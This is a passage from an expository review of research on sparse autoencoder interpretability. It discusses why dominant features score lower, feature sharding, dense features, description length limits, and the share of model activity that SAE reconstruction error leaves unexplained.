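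| Type of SAE | Score of the most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 49 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 100 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 50 |
| P-annealed | 67.1% | −3.2 | 292 |
| ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 1,383 |

Zhang and Wang suspect that the last two types show no deficit because their L0 was so high. The typical gated SAE had more active features than the activations had dimensions, so no feature could be very dominant. That would explain the order of the table fairly well. But when they grouped all the SAEs by L0, between 50% and 68% of the SAEs in each group had a significant deficit, even in the group with an L0 of 1,000 to 5,000. If a high L0 hides the deficit, that group's share should have been much lower.

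The gap also depends on the set of SAEs, and perhaps on the language model. It was −6.3 points for SAEBench's Pythia-160M SAEs, but +2.7 and +0.6 for the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 small and OPT-125M. Another public set for GPT-2 small had a gap of −1.4, so the language model alone doesn't determine it.

Among the larger models, the dominant quarter did worse in 75% of the SAEs tested for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 41.7%, 50% and 41.7% for the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The Qwen3 SAEs show no sign of a general deficit, even though they are BatchTopK SAEs, the type with the largest gap on smaller models.

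### What the checks add

Dominant features fire more often than others, but that doesn't explain the gap. When Zhang and Wang paired each dominant feature with a less dominant one from the same SAE that fires about equally often, the gap was 2.0 to 2.5 points, depending on how close the match had to be, compared with 1.6 in the same data without matching. They note that the paired features could still differ in kind. For example, the dominant ones might more often be about grammar or position.

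They also replaced Mistral-7B with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, as the describer, the judge or both. The gap appeared in all four combinations of describer and judge but ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points, so the check supports the direction of the effect far better than its size. The six SAEs tested may also not be typical, because their average gap with the original models was 11.3 points, about five times that of the whole benchmark.

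For two SAEs with large gaps, a yes-or-no test on the same features found no gap. Zhang and Wang take this as a sign that yes-or-no tests miss something. In another experiment, they showed that such tests can't detect when a description swaps strong and medium activations, while their own test detected the swap for all 80 artificial features. But a test that only checks whether a feature fires can't be expected to detect an error about how strongly it fires. The comparison fits the view that dominant features differ in how predictable their strength is, but it doesn't show that they have more meanings.

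Artificial data gives more direct evidence because the true concepts are known. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on data made from 128 concepts. For each feature, they compared its correlations with the best-matching and second-best-matching concepts. A small difference suggests that the feature mixes two concepts. In 71 of the 105 SAEs, the difference was significantly smaller for dominant features. All 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed this pattern, which supports the L0 explanation for that type, but only 3 of the 15 gated SAEs did.

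A second measure asks how reliably a concept is present when the feature fires:

$$\frac{r - p}{1 - p}$$

Here r is the share of the feature's firings in which the concept is present, and p is how common the concept is overall. A feature that fires only when the concept is present scores 1, and one that fires regardless of it scores about 0. Across 210 SAEs, the dominant features averaged 0.08 to 0.09 and the others 0.10 to 0.11. Dominant features did worse again, but both groups scored close to 0, so even the less dominant features were hardly clean in this setting.

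The dominant features also matched their best single concept better than the other features did, with an average correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.27. Both groups matched "either of two concepts" more closely, at 0.62 for the dominant features and 0.36 for the others. A feature that fires for either of two unrelated concepts is polysemantic, so these results point towards polysemanticity in the dominant features. But the artificial concepts have no content, and in real text the two might be related enough to count as one.

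### Feature sharding

Zhang and Wang also found that dominant features are more often near-duplicates, meaning their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Some of these pairs show what they call feature sharding, where two features write almost the same direction into the network but fire in different contexts.

The worked example is a pair of features from a 65,536-feature TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74 but their encoder directions only 0.21, so the two features produce similar outputs in response to different inputs. On test text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

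To test whether the two features have the same effect, Zhang and Wang added each one's direction to the model's activations at the end of 18 prompts, such as "The committee's primary", where neither feature was already active. Both additions made "aim" a more likely next word, raising its score by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, clearly more than two unrelated directions did. We'd expect this from directions so similar, and they picked "aim" after an exploratory search, so the experiment confirms the overlap but adds little to it.

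Each of the two features has a clear meaning and would count towards the interpretable share, but the split makes it harder to explain what caused an output. If determiners matter to a prediction, the explanation will cite "the" in one sentence and possessives in the next, and a reader can easily miss their common role. This example looks much like ordinary feature splitting. Zhang and Wang describe, but don't demonstrate, a worse case in which a concept such as colour is divided by something irrelevant, so that one feature covers colour in sentences with gendered words and another covers it elsewhere. A judge would probably label both "colour" and pass them, although each misses many mentions of colour.

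Sharding seems uncommon across a whole dictionary. Depending on the type of SAE, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the features in the most dominant quarter have a near-duplicate. Of the near-duplicate pairs examined, about 22% fire at largely separate positions, and most of the rest overlap in some way. In absorption, by contrast, the specific feature's firings fall within the general concept. GPT-5.6 Sol read examples from the separate pairs without knowing how they had been chosen. It consistently identified two branches of a common category, such as "they" and "he or she", in 16% of these pairs, and did not have enough evidence to judge about half.

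Among the ten most dominant features, however, between 21% and 40% have a near-duplicate in the dominant quarter, again depending on the type of SAE. Someone who traces a model's computation will encounter those features very often.

### Features that fire almost everywhere

Some learned features are dense, meaning they fire on a large fraction of all tokens. They look like failures because an SAE is supposed to use each feature rarely. Zhang and Wang found that in the median SAE, only about 0.02% to 0.04% of features fire more than 90% of the time, or 13 to 26 features in a dictionary of 65,536. The highest share was 10%, in a JumpReLU SAE for Pythia.

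A few features that fire on most tokens barely affect the interpretable share, but they do affect individual explanations. Twenty features that each fire on 90% of tokens add 18 to the L0. In an SAE with an L0 of 50, they would make up more than a third of the active features on a typical token.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) argues that many dense features reflect something real in the model. The paper found that dense features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which makes sense because an SAE's activations can't be negative. If the model tracks a quantity that is +3 on one token and −2 on the next, the SAE needs one feature for positive values and another for negative values. Together, the two fire on nearly every token.

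They also removed the part of activation space that the dense features cover and trained new SAEs on what was left. This suppressed dense features in the new SAEs, which is good evidence that these features come from the residual stream itself. If training produced them regardless of the data, the new SAEs should have had them too.

Sun and Stolfo sort dense features into six classes: those that track position in the text, bind information to its context, regulate how spread out the next-token prediction is, relate to particular output letters, mark parts of speech, and capture the directions along which activations vary most. The mix shifts from structure in early layers to meaning in middle layers and output signals in the last layers.

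Standard tests work badly on dense features. A detection test needs passages where the feature is off, and there are hardly any for a feature that fires nearly everywhere. A position feature also fires on passages that share only the token's position, so a judge who reads only the words would call it polysemantic. A low score for a dense feature is therefore weak evidence that it has several meanings. But a feature can be useful without having a single meaning. One that helps to reconstruct the direction of greatest variation may be essential to the SAE and still have no description that a person would find natural.

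### Descriptions with room for several meanings

Most automated tests allow one description per feature and don't penalise a polysemantic feature whose description names all its meanings. Zhang and Wang tried to prevent this by asking for at most 15 words, but the descriptions averaged 23. When they raised the limit to 30 and then 60 words on a set of 28 SAEs, the overall score rose from 57.3% to 60.2%. The dominant features stayed about as far behind, by 4.5, 4.1 and 4.8 points at the three limits. If they were behind because their extra meanings didn't fit into a short description, more room should have helped them most. However, Mistral-7B wrote every description from the 20 passages that activated the feature most strongly, so a description of any length couldn't include a meaning that appears only in weaker ones.

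A better approach would be to sample firings from the whole range, sort them into groups by meaning and describe each group separately. The result could then be a number of meanings instead of a pass or fail. If group k contains a fraction $p_k$ of the firings, one simple choice is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

N is 2 for a feature whose activations are split evenly between French and dogs, and 1.1 for one with 95% of its activations on French. A researcher could report the share of features with N below several cutoffs, such as 1.2, to show how much the share depends on that choice.

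The sorting would still depend on judgement. Researchers could count one meaning or three in the base64 feature that splits into three in a larger dictionary, and in Cammarata's neuron for the Titanic, other voyages and steam engines. A fixed rule for when two groups are unrelated would let researchers apply the same standard to SAEs of different sizes, though it wouldn't remove the disagreement.

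### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs an activation vector exactly, so we can write

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and e is the error. The interpretable share is a percentage of learned features, and those features only produce $\hat{x}$. Whatever the network represents in e belongs to none of them. Even a dictionary with a share of 100% tells us nothing about it.

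The error can be fairly large. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. Even with 1,024 features active at a time, it explained only 86.4% of the variance. Variance scales with the square of length, so the remaining 13.6% corresponds to an error vector about 37% as long as the activations' typical distance from their mean.

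Evidence suggests that the SAE tends to lose information that the model uses, so its error matters more than random noise would. In a test published in 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then did the same with a random error of equal size. The SAE's error changed the predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random error did, and Claflin got a factor of about 3.

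Claflin also showed that part of the error is predictable. A second network estimated the error from the SAE's feature activations and cut the total error by 23.4%. He thinks the missing part includes how concepts combine, such as "surprise" with "birthday" or with "diagnosis", and that ordinary SAEs can't capture this because they only add features together.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Simple weighted sums of the features made up 95.5% of the correction, and only 4.5% needed combinations of features. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of the rest. He also limited the SAE to its 250 strongest features per token, so the second network may have partly restored what that limit removed. The results are still convincing evidence that the error has structure and that an SAE's features don't capture everything the model represents.

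The size of the error also affects comparisons between SAEs, because an SAE can look more interpretable by leaving out difficult material. Zhang and Wang compared 246 SAEs from SAEBench and found that the ones preserving more of the model's performance tended to have lower automated interpretability scores, with a rank correlation of −0.66 overall and −0.88 for dictionaries of 4,096 features. Differences in L0 probably explain much of this, since activating more features improves the reconstruction and often lowers the scores. Whatever the cause, the SAE with the highest score will often have a larger error.

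An SAE with a lower share of interpretable features can explain more of the network. Suppose one SAE explains 70% of the variance and 90% of its features pass, while another explains 90% and 80% pass. If passing and failing features contribute equally on average, the first SAE's interpretable features account for about 63% of the variance and the second's for about 72%. This calculation is rough because overlapping features don't divide the variance neatly, and a small part of the variance can strongly affect the model's output.
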